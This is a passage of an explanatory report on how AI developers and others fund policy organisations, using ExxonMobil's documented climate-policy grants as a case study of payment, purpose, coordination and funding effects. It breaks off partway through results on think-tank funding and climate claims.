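# Funding ties between AI developers and policy organisations: the ExxonMobil precedent and the case for disclosure

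## Think tanks, advocacy groups and how money reaches them

A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and tries to bring its findings and recommendations to policymakers. Most American think tanks are private nonprofits that depend on gifts and grants, some of which come from companies whose business the policies would affect. The best-documented example is the oil company ExxonMobil, which for years funded a network of groups that argued against action on climate change. AI developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models, now face possible regulation too. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies pay for policy work, and so do people who want governments to regulate them more strictly.

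Brookings' *The Fifth Estate* (2016), a book on think tanks' role in American government, cites scholars who say think tanks differ in size, money, staff and ideology, and in how they balance research and advocacy. Some resemble universities without students, while others are hard to tell apart from campaign groups. The term "policy organisation" covers any think tank, institute, university centre or advocacy group that publishes research or recommendations on public policy.

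### How a paper reaches the people who decide

The political scientist E. J. Fagan studied four think tanks with close ties to the Republican or Democratic party. He said in an interview, *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann 2024), that they see acting like "surrogate staff for policymakers" as their best route to influence. They draft proposals, brief officials and supply people for government jobs. In many other democracies, the parties control their own think tanks and public money helps fund them. American parties have the same needs, but in the United States the money comes from a fairly small number of rich donors with strong views.

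The timing of a think tank's study matters as much as its content. Fagan describes how two congressional staffers grew angry with the American Enterprise Institute, then the leading conservative think tank, because it published a study against subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress voted on them. The institute's president replied that he had not been trying to influence the vote. In 1973 the staffers helped found the Heritage Foundation, which wrote quickly, published before votes and lobbied on what it published. According to Fagan, most think tanks founded since have followed that model. Fagan once worked at one where three people did research, two lobbied on it and two handled publicity.

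An idea can also take decades to become law. In the late 1980s Heritage developed a plan that would require every American to buy health insurance. Democrats later built the Affordable Care Act of 2010 around the same framework, over Heritage's opposition. Analysts at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, wrote the memo on the procedure used to get the act through Congress.

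Testimony is a more visible channel. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine on foreign policy, reported that 237 of 622 nongovernmental witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee over two congressional sessions came from think tanks. Foreign policy may be unusual, but LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* reports that, across issues, committees call think-tank witnesses more readily on subjects where the parties disagree more.

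The broadest evidence that government bodies use think tanks' work comes from citations. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) collected about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021 and traced which ones government bodies cited. Cited documents that referred to no scientific research usually came from other government bodies, while those that cited at least one scientific publication came most often from think tanks. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. A citation proves only that somebody used the document, and one scientific reference is a low threshold for calling a paper science-based.

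Regulators hear from policy organisations through a formal procedure. A federal agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a draft, take public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, and consider them before it issues the final version. Journalists have a simpler procedure. Fagan said that a reporter who needs a conservative and a progressive voice on a policy dispute may call a think tank on each side and ask for an expert.

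### Why a company pays someone else to make its case

Large companies lobby, testify and comment in their own names, but officials discount what they say because they know the companies have a stake in the outcome. If a charity or research institute with no obvious interest makes the same point, it looks like corroboration. In 2010, Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, was funding outside advocates to oppose a ban on the product. One of its executives wrote in an email that year that the company had to stay "in the background", or people would find the information less believable.

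*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) includes the email and looks for the same behaviour on a large scale. It matches comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from the charitable foundations of big American corporations. In the year after a gift, the recipient was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company had also commented on. The recipient's comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

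Two explanations fit these results. The gift may lead the group to comment, or the company may look for groups that already agree with it and pay them so that they can afford to speak up. Bertrand and colleagues do not rule out the second explanation, but they think the timing makes it less likely, because a company would have to target its gifts very precisely. They also point out that, even if it is correct, a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will take the group's decision to comment as a sign of independent concern, when the company has in effect chosen which of its allies the regulator will hear.

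Tax also makes giving attractive, because a company can generally deduct gifts to charity from its taxable income, but not spending on lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of charitable giving by the foundations of large US corporations may have political motives. That would be about two and a half times what corporations give through political action committees each year, or 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. The estimate is inferred from patterns of giving and covers charities of every kind, so it does not measure what companies pay think tanks.

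Companies also have plainer reasons to fund think tanks. Think tanks plan years ahead, which Fagan says most interest groups do badly, and a company may want a question studied by people who know the subject better than its own staff.

### The legal forms

US tax law classifies nonprofits largely by the section of the tax code that covers them, which determines how much political activity each may engage in. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress, sets out most of the rules. The definition of a donor-advised fund comes from the IRS, the federal tax agency.

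| Form | What it is | Lobbying | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | A nonprofit with educational, scientific or other charitable aims and a range of donors, who can deduct their gifts | Limited | Forbidden |
| Private foundation, 501(c)(3) | A charity with few sources of money, often a single family or company | Generally subject to a 20% tax on the amount spent | Forbidden |
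| Donor-advised fund | An account inside a 501(c)(3) charity; the donor recommends where the money goes | The charity's limits apply | Forbidden |
| Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | A "social welfare" organisation; donors generally get no deduction | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | A body that companies in an industry join and pay for | Unlimited, if it serves the association's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity |
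| Political action committee | A fund for influencing elections, under section 527 | Not its function | Its main function |

Most think tanks are public charities, which may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislative body has officially requested, and contact with an agency about anything other than legislation, such as comments on a proposed rule. A think tank can therefore do much of its ordinary work without using any of its lobbying allowance.

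How much a charity may lobby depends on which test it uses. Under the default test, the IRS considers the money and time that go into lobbying and judges whether they amount to a substantial part of the charity's activities, with no fixed percentage. A charity may instead choose a numerical test, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The limit then starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of the charity's spending and falls in steps to 5% of everything above $1.5 million. A think tank with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one with a budget of $17 million would reach the ceiling of $1 million. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2% of eligible charities had chosen the numerical test.

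A charity that wants to do more lobbying can set up a second organisation to do it. When the Supreme Court upheld the limit on lobbying by charities in 1983, it observed that a group could run a 501(c)(4) for lobbying alongside a 501(c)(3) that takes tax-deductible gifts for its other work. Such pairs are now common in Washington, so anyone who wants to know who funds a think tank may also have to look at its sister organisation.

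Political action committees are further removed from research. Of these, super PACs have mattered most in AI politics. They may raise unlimited sums and spend them on advertising for or against candidates, but may not give money to candidates. They too can have associated nonprofits. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the super PAC network Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections.

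Donor-advised funds change who appears to be giving. If a technology executive pays $1 million into such a fund and later recommends a grant to a think tank, the grant comes from the charity that runs the fund, which has had legal control of the money since it arrived. A pass-through funder is a body that takes money from one donor and gives it to another organisation without the first donor's name attached. Foundations and trade associations can also act as pass-through funders.

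### Who pays for AI policy work

Developers spend money on policy work directly, through their own lobbyists and grants, and through trade associations. The Data Center Coalition, for example, includes both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies also give through charitable foundations. Philanthropies with no product to sell are a large source of money for work on AI risks. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Governments fund research through grants and contracts.

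Wealthy individuals are harder to classify, since many of them made their money in the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. This super PAC network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which favours stronger safeguards. These are legally personal gifts, so a list of corporate donations would omit them.

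The two networks and their affiliates account for much of the visible spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Lobbying costs more. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That total overstates their AI income by counting in full any filing that mentions AI along with other subjects, but it also omits lobbying by companies' own staff.

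*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, but their numbers come from official filings. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

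These figures all describe lobbying and elections. They leave out developers' grants to think tanks, gifts to university centres and fees paid to consultants who never register as lobbyists. For example, Bloomberg Government reports that an AI defence company gets advice on its message from a prominent lobbying firm that is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private.

A congressional aide reading a think tank's paper on AI regulation can fairly easily find out what OpenAI or Meta spent on lobbying last quarter. It is harder to find out whether either company helped pay for the paper. Can outsiders tell who pays for AI policy research, and if not, what would let them?

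## What the ExxonMobil records show and where they came from

In January 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that wants governments to limit greenhouse gas emissions, published a study of ExxonMobil's gifts to policy organisations. In *Smoke, Mirrors & Hot Air*, Shulman, Abend and Meyer (2007) counted 43 organisations that took a total of $15.8 million from the company between 1998 and 2005. They argued that these groups had spread doubt about climate science on ExxonMobil's behalf, and that the company had copied the method from tobacco firms. ExxonMobil paid lobbyists far more over the same eight years, a total of more than $61 million.

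The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes regulation of business, received the most, about $2 million. The American Enterprise Institute and a research centre at the American Council for Capital Formation received about $1.6 million each. Many of the 43 groups relied on the same experts. Sallie Baliunas, an astrophysicist who suggested that the sun might explain recent warming, had formal ties to at least nine groups that ExxonMobil funded. A reader who saw the same argument from several institutes could easily think that several independent teams had reached it.

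### Where the figures came from

Shulman and colleagues found most of the payments in ExxonMobil's own publications, without needing leaked or court-ordered documents. Their endnotes cite the company's giving reports, under titles such as "Worldwide Contributions and Community Investments", for six of the eight years, and tax forms for 1999 and 2000. They acknowledged that no court had yet ordered ExxonMobil to release its internal papers on climate. Researchers who study the tobacco industry do have internal company files, because a legal settlement with 46 American states made the companies put them online.

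These reports were routine publications about corporate charity. Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, was already itemising its policy grants in 1982. Its list for that year also includes environmental gifts, such as $15,000 to the Sierra Club.

The policy section of the 2002 report, ExxonMobil's *Public Information and Policy Research*, is seven pages long. Each line gives an organisation's name, its location and an amount, and some lines add a purpose. The gifts total $5.6 million. The list includes 26 of the study's 43 groups, and those 26 received $2.1 million, or 38% of the total.

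An asterisk marks money that came from the corporation itself, not its charitable foundation. A foundation must list its grants on a public tax form, but a corporation does not have to publish its gifts. In 2002 the corporation gave $2.4 million of the $5.6 million. That money would not have appeared on the foundation's tax form, so the study depended on a list that ExxonMobil chose to publish.

### Payment, purpose and coordination

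A document about a funding tie may prove that the funder paid the recipient, what the payment was for, or that the two coordinated their work. Proof of the payment alone does not establish its purpose or show that they coordinated.

ExxonMobil's lists prove payment about as well as any document could, because the company that made the payments wrote them. They are weaker evidence of what the payments were for. In 2002 the American Council for Capital Formation's centre received $199,523 for "Climate Change Activities", which identifies the subject but not what ExxonMobil hoped the centre would argue. The same list gives no purpose for a $50,000 payment to the Atlas Economic Research Foundation, which supports free-market think tanks around the world.

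Shulman and colleagues cited a memo from April 1998 as evidence of purpose. It was drafted by Joe Walker, who handled public relations for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. He wrote it for a small task force called the Global Climate Science Team, whose members included Randy Randol, a lobbyist for Exxon, and Myron Ebell of Frontiers of Freedom, a conservative policy group. The team proposed a national media campaign against the science behind the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to cut emissions. They also wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate. Walker wrote that "victory will be achieved" when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science".

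The memo proves that a group that included an Exxon lobbyist planned a campaign to create doubt. But it is a trade association's draft, and it does not prove that Exxon's management approved the plan or that any particular grant paid for it. Shulman and colleagues inferred both from what happened next. The giving lists offer some support for both inferences, because several later grants paid for climate "outreach" by groups like those in the task force.

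The 2007 evidence was weakest on coordination. The Competitive Enterprise Institute sued the federal government in 2000 and 2003 over a report on how climate change would affect the United States. In June 2002 Ebell, who had moved to the institute, emailed Philip Cooney, a White House official, to thank him for asking for help with another climate report. ExxonMobil's list for 2002 includes a $60,000 grant to the institute for "Legal Activities". Shulman and colleagues presented the grant as key evidence that ExxonMobil, the institute and the White House were part of one scheme.

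The email, which activists obtained through a freedom of information request, shows that the institute and the White House were working together. The list shows that ExxonMobil paid for some kind of legal work. Neither document shows that ExxonMobil asked for the 2003 lawsuit or knew about it in advance.

The tobacco files contain much stronger proof. In 1993 the cigarette maker Philip Morris secretly created The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a front group, meaning an organisation that presents itself as independent but is created or directed by a company. APCO, a public relations firm, agreed to run the coalition day to day and draft its speeches and opinion articles. The nearest equivalent in the ExxonMobil study was Tech Central Station, an online magazine that received $95,000 from the company in 2003. Its publisher, the DCI Group, was also a registered lobbyist for ExxonMobil,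 but the magazine named ExxonMobil as a sponsor on its website.

### Frontiers of Freedom

Malcolm Wallop, a former senator, founded Frontiers of Freedom in 1996 to defend property rights and oppose environmental regulation. According to Shulman and colleagues, ExxonMobil gave it $232,000 in 2002, nearly a third of its annual budget, to help launch a centre that would work mainly on climate change. ExxonMobil's list confirms the amount but divides it into three grants:

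- $100,000 for the new centre
- $97,000 for climate change outreach
- $35,000 for climate change science projects

Less than half of the money therefore went to the centre by name, though all of it may have supported related work.

The "nearly a third" figure comes from the *New York Times*. *Exxon Backs Groups That Question Global Warming* (Lee, 2003) reported that the group had a budget of about $700,000 and had received only $40,000 from ExxonMobil the year before. George Landrith, the group's president, told Lee that the new money would be spread over three years. If he was right and the group spent it evenly, ExxonMobil was paying for about 11% of the budget each year. A payer's list cannot show whether this happened, because it records when the money was paid and not when the recipient spent it.

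Shulman and colleagues also give conflicting figures for ExxonMobil's total funding of the group. They write that the company had spent $857,000 on the group's climate work since 1998, but their table lists about $1 million in total gifts, almost half of which ExxonMobil had designated for climate projects. A later tally, the Climate Investigations Center's *Frontiers of Freedom*, puts the climate grants at more than $600,000. The $857,000 must therefore include general support.

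The new centre's only staff member was Robert Ferguson, who had worked for Republicans in Congress for 24 years. He brought scientists to Capitol Hill to talk about global warming and the health effects of mercury. "We don't lobby, we educate," he told Lee. By 2006 the centre's website featured a 38-page guide to climate science that Ferguson had written for policymakers and that had not been peer reviewed.

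The records prove that ExxonMobil paid this group, and they give a purpose for most of the 2002 money. They also show that one of the group's staff had belonged to the 1998 task force. No document shows that ExxonMobil chose or edited what Ferguson wrote.

A published list may do little to help the people who need it, as a briefing in September 2005 showed. Indur Goklany, an analyst at the National Center for Policy Analysis, presented a paper at the National Press Club in Washington that favoured adapting to global warming over cutting emissions. Neither Goklany nor the paper mentioned that ExxonMobil had given the centre $315,000 between 1998 and 2004, and the funding came out only because someone in the audience asked.

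ExxonMobil had listed its grants to the centre in its own reports. This is funder-side disclosure, in which the funder lists those it has paid. To use it, a reader must already suspect a particular funder and then find the right list. Recipient-side disclosure, in which the organisation names its funders, would have let everyone see the tie without guessing. A funding statement on the first page of a paper meant to influence policy would have been simpler still.

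### How activists built ExxonSecrets

The study drew on earlier work by Greenpeace, whose American branch had been collecting information on opponents of climate policy since the late 1990s and launched an online database, ExxonSecrets, in 2004. DeSmog's *ExxonMobil's Funding of Climate Science Denial* describes its sources as ExxonMobil's giving reports and the ExxonMobil Foundation's tax forms.

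Kert Davies, who founded Greenpeace's American research unit, led the project. The researchers recorded the grants to each organisation and linked the organisations to their staff and advisers. The website showed these links as network maps. A journalist could look up an expert and see which organisations the expert belonged to and how much ExxonMobil had given each one. Davies told Inside Climate News, in *Years After ‘ExxonSecrets,’ Activist Applauds New Spotlight on Old Nemesis*, that the project also criticised reporters who quoted such experts without mentioning the money.

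The count grew as researchers added years and organisations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *ExxonMobil Climate Denial Funding 1998 2014* (2015) updated the 2007 table using the same kinds of records. Climate Files' *ExxonMobil Funding of 3rd Party Organizations 1992 2018* later combined Greenpeace's collection with documents that a Brown University project had found for missing years.

| Tally | Years | Total |
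|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues | 1998–2005 | $15.8 million |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 1998–2014 | $31.0 million |
| DeSmog | 1997–2015 | $33.8 million |
| Climate Files | 1997–2018 | $39.2 million |

The tallies cover different years and somewhat different groups, so the differences between them do not mean that one is right and the others wrong. The largest total includes $4.4 million for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation. DeSmog assumes that the Chamber had received money before it first appeared on ExxonMobil's list in 2014, and therefore considers its own total too low.

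Davies acknowledged that the database could show whom ExxonMobil paid, but not how the company had planned the funding after 1997. He still wanted to know "Who ran it and who authorized it?", and published lists of grants could not tell him.

### What the company knew

Many more internal papers became public in 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists published documents from fossil fuel companies and their trade groups. Inside Climate News drew on thousands of pages of Exxon's files to describe the company's climate research in the late 1970s. Davies, who had studied Exxon for most of his adult life, had not known about this research programme.

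These papers added evidence of what ExxonMobil knew, which bears on whether its managers believed the doubts that some of its grantees spread. Payment records and lists of grants could not show that. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee in 2024, the researcher Geoffrey Supran traced the industry's knowledge further back. The physicist Edward Teller had warned the American Petroleum Institute about global warming in 1959. From 1979 to 1983, the institute and several large oil companies, including Exxon, ran a task force to follow climate research. This history is useful background for an audit of funding ties, but it reveals little about what any particular grant paid for.

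A House committee obtained newer papers by subpoena from ExxonMobil and other oil companies, and Democrats in Congress published a report based on them in 2024. One released ExxonMobil document collects press coverage of the company's ties to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that works with state legislators. In a companion document, Higgins, an information specialist at the company, explained that she had separated mentions of a board or leadership role from mentions of membership or funding.

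That distinction is also useful to an outside auditor, because a board seat, unlike a donation alone, gives a company a say in what the group does. But the two documents show only that ExxonMobil's staff were tracking what others had written about the relationship. The payments were already public, and ExxonMobil's list for 2002 shows $193,200 to the council.

### The Atlas letters and cheques

The best evidence of coordination came from a recipient's files. Atlas Network, formerly the Atlas Economic Research Foundation, had exchanged letters with Exxon and later ExxonMobil since the 1990s. DeSmog's *‘A Valuable And Generous Ally’* published some of them in 2024, and hundreds more documents followed in 2025. Several of the published copies carry the stamp of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, which suggests they came from its archives.

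Dembicki (2025), in *Exxon funded thinktanks to spread climate denial in Latin America, documents reveal*, drew on the later batch to report that by 1997 Exxon was satisfied with its support for American groups and asked Atlas to help it develop free-market think tanks abroad. Exxon sent Atlas a cheque for $50,000 the following year. Atlas's partners translated a booklet against the climate treaty into Spanish and held seminars in Argentina shortly before UN climate talks there. Atlas told Exxon that it could have done little of this without the company's money.

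The correspondence shows that Atlas shaped projects to suit its donor. In May 2000, Atlas's president, Alejandro Chafuen, sent Randol a proposal to challenge a forthcoming report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The budget included $17,500 for printing and $6,000 for briefing journalists. Chafuen proposed to measure success partly by articles placed, media appearances and invitations to congressional hearings. In June, ExxonMobil sent $65,000 for work related to the report.

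Less than two weeks later Atlas returned the cheque. Brad Lips, its new chief operating officer, wrote that Atlas no longer felt confident that it could do the project as planned. In an internal memo that month he complained that Atlas used to write a proposal for ExxonMobil and then call it Atlas's environment programme. He wanted Atlas to set its own goals first and then look for donors. The episode is good evidence of how a funder can shape a group's agenda. It also shows that counting the cheques ExxonMobil wrote can overstate how much money a group kept.

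ExxonMobil gave Atlas $55,000 for work on climate change, sustainable development and corporate responsibility, according to a letter from the company (ExxonMobil, 2004). It asked Atlas to pass some of the money to think tanks in Africa, Latin America and Asia, and added that the Institut Molinari, a new think tank in France, "should receive a small grant". A receipt from Chafuen (2004) gives the number and date of the cheque. Together the two documents prove that ExxonMobil paid Atlas, what the money was for and that the company helped to choose who would get it next, but not that the French institute received the grant.

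Atlas acted here as a pass-through funder. Lips reported to ExxonMobil in January 2004 that Atlas had sent some of the company's money to think tanks in Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh and India, in grants of $2,500 to $6,000. He promised that in future Atlas would tell such recipients where the money came from, which suggests that some of them had not known. Readers of the think tanks' work could not have learned this from ExxonMobil's list, which named Atlas as the recipient.

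Atlas presented this distance as an advantage. In a document on the benefits of supporting it, Atlas wrote that donations it passed on at its own discretion would "inject an added measure of independence and credibility" into think tanks' studies. Monsanto stayed in the background for much the same reason. Dembicki also quotes Atlas's notes on a 2000 meeting with Exxon executives, which describe Exxon's aim as "to help, but not be known for its help". The notes are Atlas's account, not a statement by Exxon.

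Another email shows that the stated purpose of a grant may be negotiable. Lips (2004) suggested that ExxonMobil describe its next cheque in general terms, as support for Atlas's work in the developing world, so that Atlas could get matching funds from the Templeton Foundation. ExxonMobil's letter in March did mention developing countries, but it also named climate change. An auditor should therefore treat the purpose on a grant list as wording the parties agreed on, and look for any related correspondence.

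Some of the documents are only funding requests. In July 2004 the Atlas Economic Research Foundation (2004) asked ExxonMobil for an extra grant to run a "war room" beside the convention centre at the next UN climate talks in Buenos Aires. According to DeSmog, the available documents do not show whether ExxonMobil agreed. The request shows what Atlas offered to do, but listing it as a funded project would be a mistake.

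Lips, now Atlas's chief executive, told reporters that its leaders at the time believed heavy environmental regulation would hurt growth in poor countries, and that climate is no longer a focus of its work. An Atlas spokesman told Dembicki that ExxonMobil had never been an important donor. Shulman and colleagues estimate that the company's gifts equalled about 6% of Atlas's spending in 2003, which supports the spokesman's claim for the budget as a whole. But Atlas had told Exxon in writing that it was indispensable to this programme, so the company may have been the programme's main donor.

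### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil called the 2007 study "deeply offensive and wrong". It said its support for policy organisations was transparent, was listed on its website and went to a broad range of groups. In an email quoted in ABC News' *Big Money Confusing Public on Global Warming*, a spokesman added that the company's funding did not imply control over what recipients wrote.

The claim of transparency is largely true for direct grants. Few companies that fund policy work make their gifts this easy to add up, and the study could not have been done without ExxonMobil's lists. The lists left out the names of groups that received less than $5,000, but those gifts came to only $38,750 in 2002, under 1% of the total.

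The lists came out late, however. Shulman and colleagues, who published in January 2007, had no company figures later than 2005. The delay was similar for the 2022 list, which ExxonMobil put online in December 2023, according to Sludge's *Think Tanks Did Not Cut Ties With Exxon Over Sting Video* (2024). A delay of about a year is too long for a congressional aide who reads a think tank's paper a week before a vote and needs to know who paid for it.

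The claim also fails for money that passed through Atlas. ExxonMobil disclosed its gifts to Atlas but not the think tanks that Atlas paid with them, so even a complete list of its direct recipients would not show where the money ended up. Journalists had noticed this by 2010, when *Exxon and the Climate Fight* described how ExxonMobil's money was still reaching opponents of climate policy through Atlas after the company had publicly promised to stop funding some of them directly.

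The denial of control is harder to test. In the 2004 letter, ExxonMobil suggested a recipient, and in the 2000 proposal, Atlas offered a project that suited the company. Neither document shows ExxonMobil telling an author what to conclude, but a company may have little need to do that if it chooses whom to fund and on what subject.

### Weak points in the list

Shulman and colleagues counted every grant to the 43 groups they studied, whatever its purpose. Their $15.8 million total therefore includes $50,000 that ExxonMobil gave the Annapolis Center in 2002 for work on children's asthma. The American Enterprise Institute, which studies many subjects, received a tenth of the total, but Climate Files found no grant to it that ExxonMobil had labelled for climate.

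Climate Files separates grants labelled for climate work from the rest. From 1998 to 2005, these made up about $4.9 million of $20.6 million, or 24%, across a longer list of groups than the 2007 study used. That share probably understates support for climate work, because groups can also spend general grants on it. The $15.8 million is best described as ExxonMobil's total support for 43 groups, some of whose work concerned climate. It is too high as a measure of spending on climate campaigns.

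Shulman and colleagues also make smaller errors. For example, they list a $25,000 grant to the Heritage Foundation in 2002 for climate change issues, but ExxonMobil's list for that year shows $75,000 with no purpose given. Their figures for grants as a share of budget also need careful interpretation. ExxonMobil's grants to the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise equalled 143% of that group's spending in 2004, presumably because the money was meant to last longer than a year. The company's gifts to the Cato Institute in 2002 equalled 0.2% of the institute's spending. Listing both organisations without these percentages would suggest that they depended on ExxonMobil to a similar degree.

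ExxonMobil also funded many organisations that nobody accuses of denying climate science. In 2002 it gave $50,000 to the Brookings Institution, $145,000 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and $90,000 each for energy policy studies at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That year it also pledged $100 million over ten years to a Stanford project on low-emission energy, more than six times the study's total. Brookings was still receiving money from ExxonMobil in 2022.

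Shulman and colleagues do mention the university grants, arguing that they gave ExxonMobil "cover" for its campaign. They may be right, but on this reading gifts to sceptics and to climate researchers both count against the company, and it is hard to see what pattern of giving would count in its favour. An audit that applied one standard would first list all the recipients, then examine what each published after receiving its grant.

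To be included in the 2007 study, a group needed at least one ExxonMobil grant, and either a grant labelled for climate work or a record of publishing what Shulman and colleagues considered misleading information on global warming. These criteria mostly excluded funded groups that accepted the science and groups that rejected it without ExxonMobil's help. The list therefore cannot show whether funded groups were more likely than others to dispute the science, a question that later researchers approached by comparing large numbers of texts. It also cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Landrith said ExxonMobil funded Frontiers of Freedom because it had seen that his group was effective and wanted to help it do more of the same.

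## Whether funding changes what an organisation says

People who compile lists of funding ties usually want readers to trust the funded work less. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A company with a stake in a policy paid the organisation.
2. Organisations that took such money write different things from similar organisations that did not.
3. The money explains the difference.
4. Readers should therefore give the organisation's work less weight.

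ExxonMobil's lists show only which groups it funded. A group that took the company's money and disputed climate science might have published the same papers without it. Researchers compare the texts of funded and unfunded groups to look for a funding effect, the tendency of funded work to favour the funder more than comparable unfunded work does.

### Sorting organisations into funded and unfunded

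A comparison needs organisations that did not take the money, but proving that a group received nothing is harder than proving that it received something. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, studied 164 organisations that had promoted doubt about climate change. He used tax records to find out which had received money from ExxonMobil or from the Koch family foundations, the charitable arm of the conglomerate Koch Industries. According to DeSmog, 84 had taken money from one or both. Farrell chose these donors as "reliable indicators" of a much larger corporate effort (Roston, 2015, *Unearthing America's Deep Network of Climate Change Deniers*).

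Farrell (2015) acknowledges in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* that many of the groups also had other corporate donors. The remaining 80 were therefore not free of corporate money, and some may have received it through donor-advised funds. If so, Farrell probably underestimated the difference between groups with and without corporate funding. He also recorded funding only as yes or no, so a think tank that got 0.2% of its budget from ExxonMobil counts the same as one that depended on the company.

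University research centres are even harder to classify by funding. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, examined 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They had to work out the main donors from websites and reports, and many centres published nothing about their funders. At the centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, only 23% of reports from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged any funding. A centre that names its donors is easier to classify as industry-funded than one that doesn't, so the classification may partly reflect how open each centre is.

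### What funded climate groups wrote

Farrell collected every text about climate change that the 164 organisations produced from 1993 to 2013. The 40,785 documents included press releases, policy studies and conference transcripts, and contained more than 39 million words. He also identified 4,556 people with ties to the organisations.

He analysed the texts with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear in the same documents and treats each group as a theme. His version also accounted for each text's year and whether its publisher had corporate funding (Shelton, 2015, *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion*).

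*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2015) reports that groups with ExxonMobil or Koch money were more likely to have published texts meant to polarise the climate debate. Between 2007 and 2013, funded groups wrote more about temperature trends, while the others wrote less about them. Funded groups also increasingly argued that carbon dioxide has benefits and that climate change is part of a long natural cycle, but the other groups' attention to these themes stayed about the same. DeSmog adds that funding made little difference to how often groups attacked Al Gore, the former vice president and climate campaigner, or wrote about laws to cap and trade emissions.

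In a hostile review of the study, Philanthropy Daily, a website about charitable giving, objected that the list mixes very different bodies. The list includes think tanks, electricity trade associations and the International Republican Institute, whose main work is promoting democracy. If one kind of organisation was more common among the funded groups, the themes could differ for that reason alone.

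Farrell's network paper partly answers this objection because it adjusts for each organisation's type, mission, assets and age. Farrell linked two organisations if they shared a person, such as a board member, and measured how often each organisation lay on the shortest path between two others, a common indicator of influence over the flow of information. Organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch funding scored significantly higher.

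He also compared the groups' texts with 14,943 articles from three newspapers, along with presidential statements and speeches in Congress. A program turned each text into a list of numbers based on its vocabulary and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Over the period, the groups' texts became more similar to the newspaper articles and presidential statements, but not noticeably more similar to the speeches in Congress.

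Funded groups' texts resembled newspaper coverage more closely than those of unfunded groups. In the fullest version of the analysis, groups tied to either donor scored 3.3 points higher for similarity, presumably on a scale of 0 to 100. The type of organisation mattered more, with advocacy groups scoring 8.0 points higher than organisations that were neither advocacy groups nor think tanks.

These scores do not establish that journalists adopted the groups' arguments, because an article that rebuts a claim uses much of the same vocabulary as one that repeats it. The Christian Science Monitor notes in *Why some Americans remain skeptical about climate change* that the analysis also did not separate news from opinion or consider the context of the words. The groups may also have been writing about topics already in the news.

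### Fourteen think tanks

A topic model can detect that a group writes about temperature records, but not what the group claims about them. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to recognise specific claims. Thirty volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, first labelled tens of thousands of paragraphs without knowing who had written them. The program then classified about 4.6 million paragraphs from 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs. On test paragraphs, it scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed claims and false alarms.

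For the funding comparison, Coan and colleagues used existing data on donations from 2003 to 2010. They calculated what share of each think tank's funding came from ten major conservative donors and compared it with the mix of claims the think tank made. Complete data existed for only 14 of the 20 think tanks. A think tank that got 10 percentage points more of its funding from these donors made, on average:

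- 4 points more of its claims about the unreliability of climate science, scientists and campaigners
- 2 points more about warming not happening, not being caused by humans or not being harmful
- 6 points fewer about climate policies and clean energy not working

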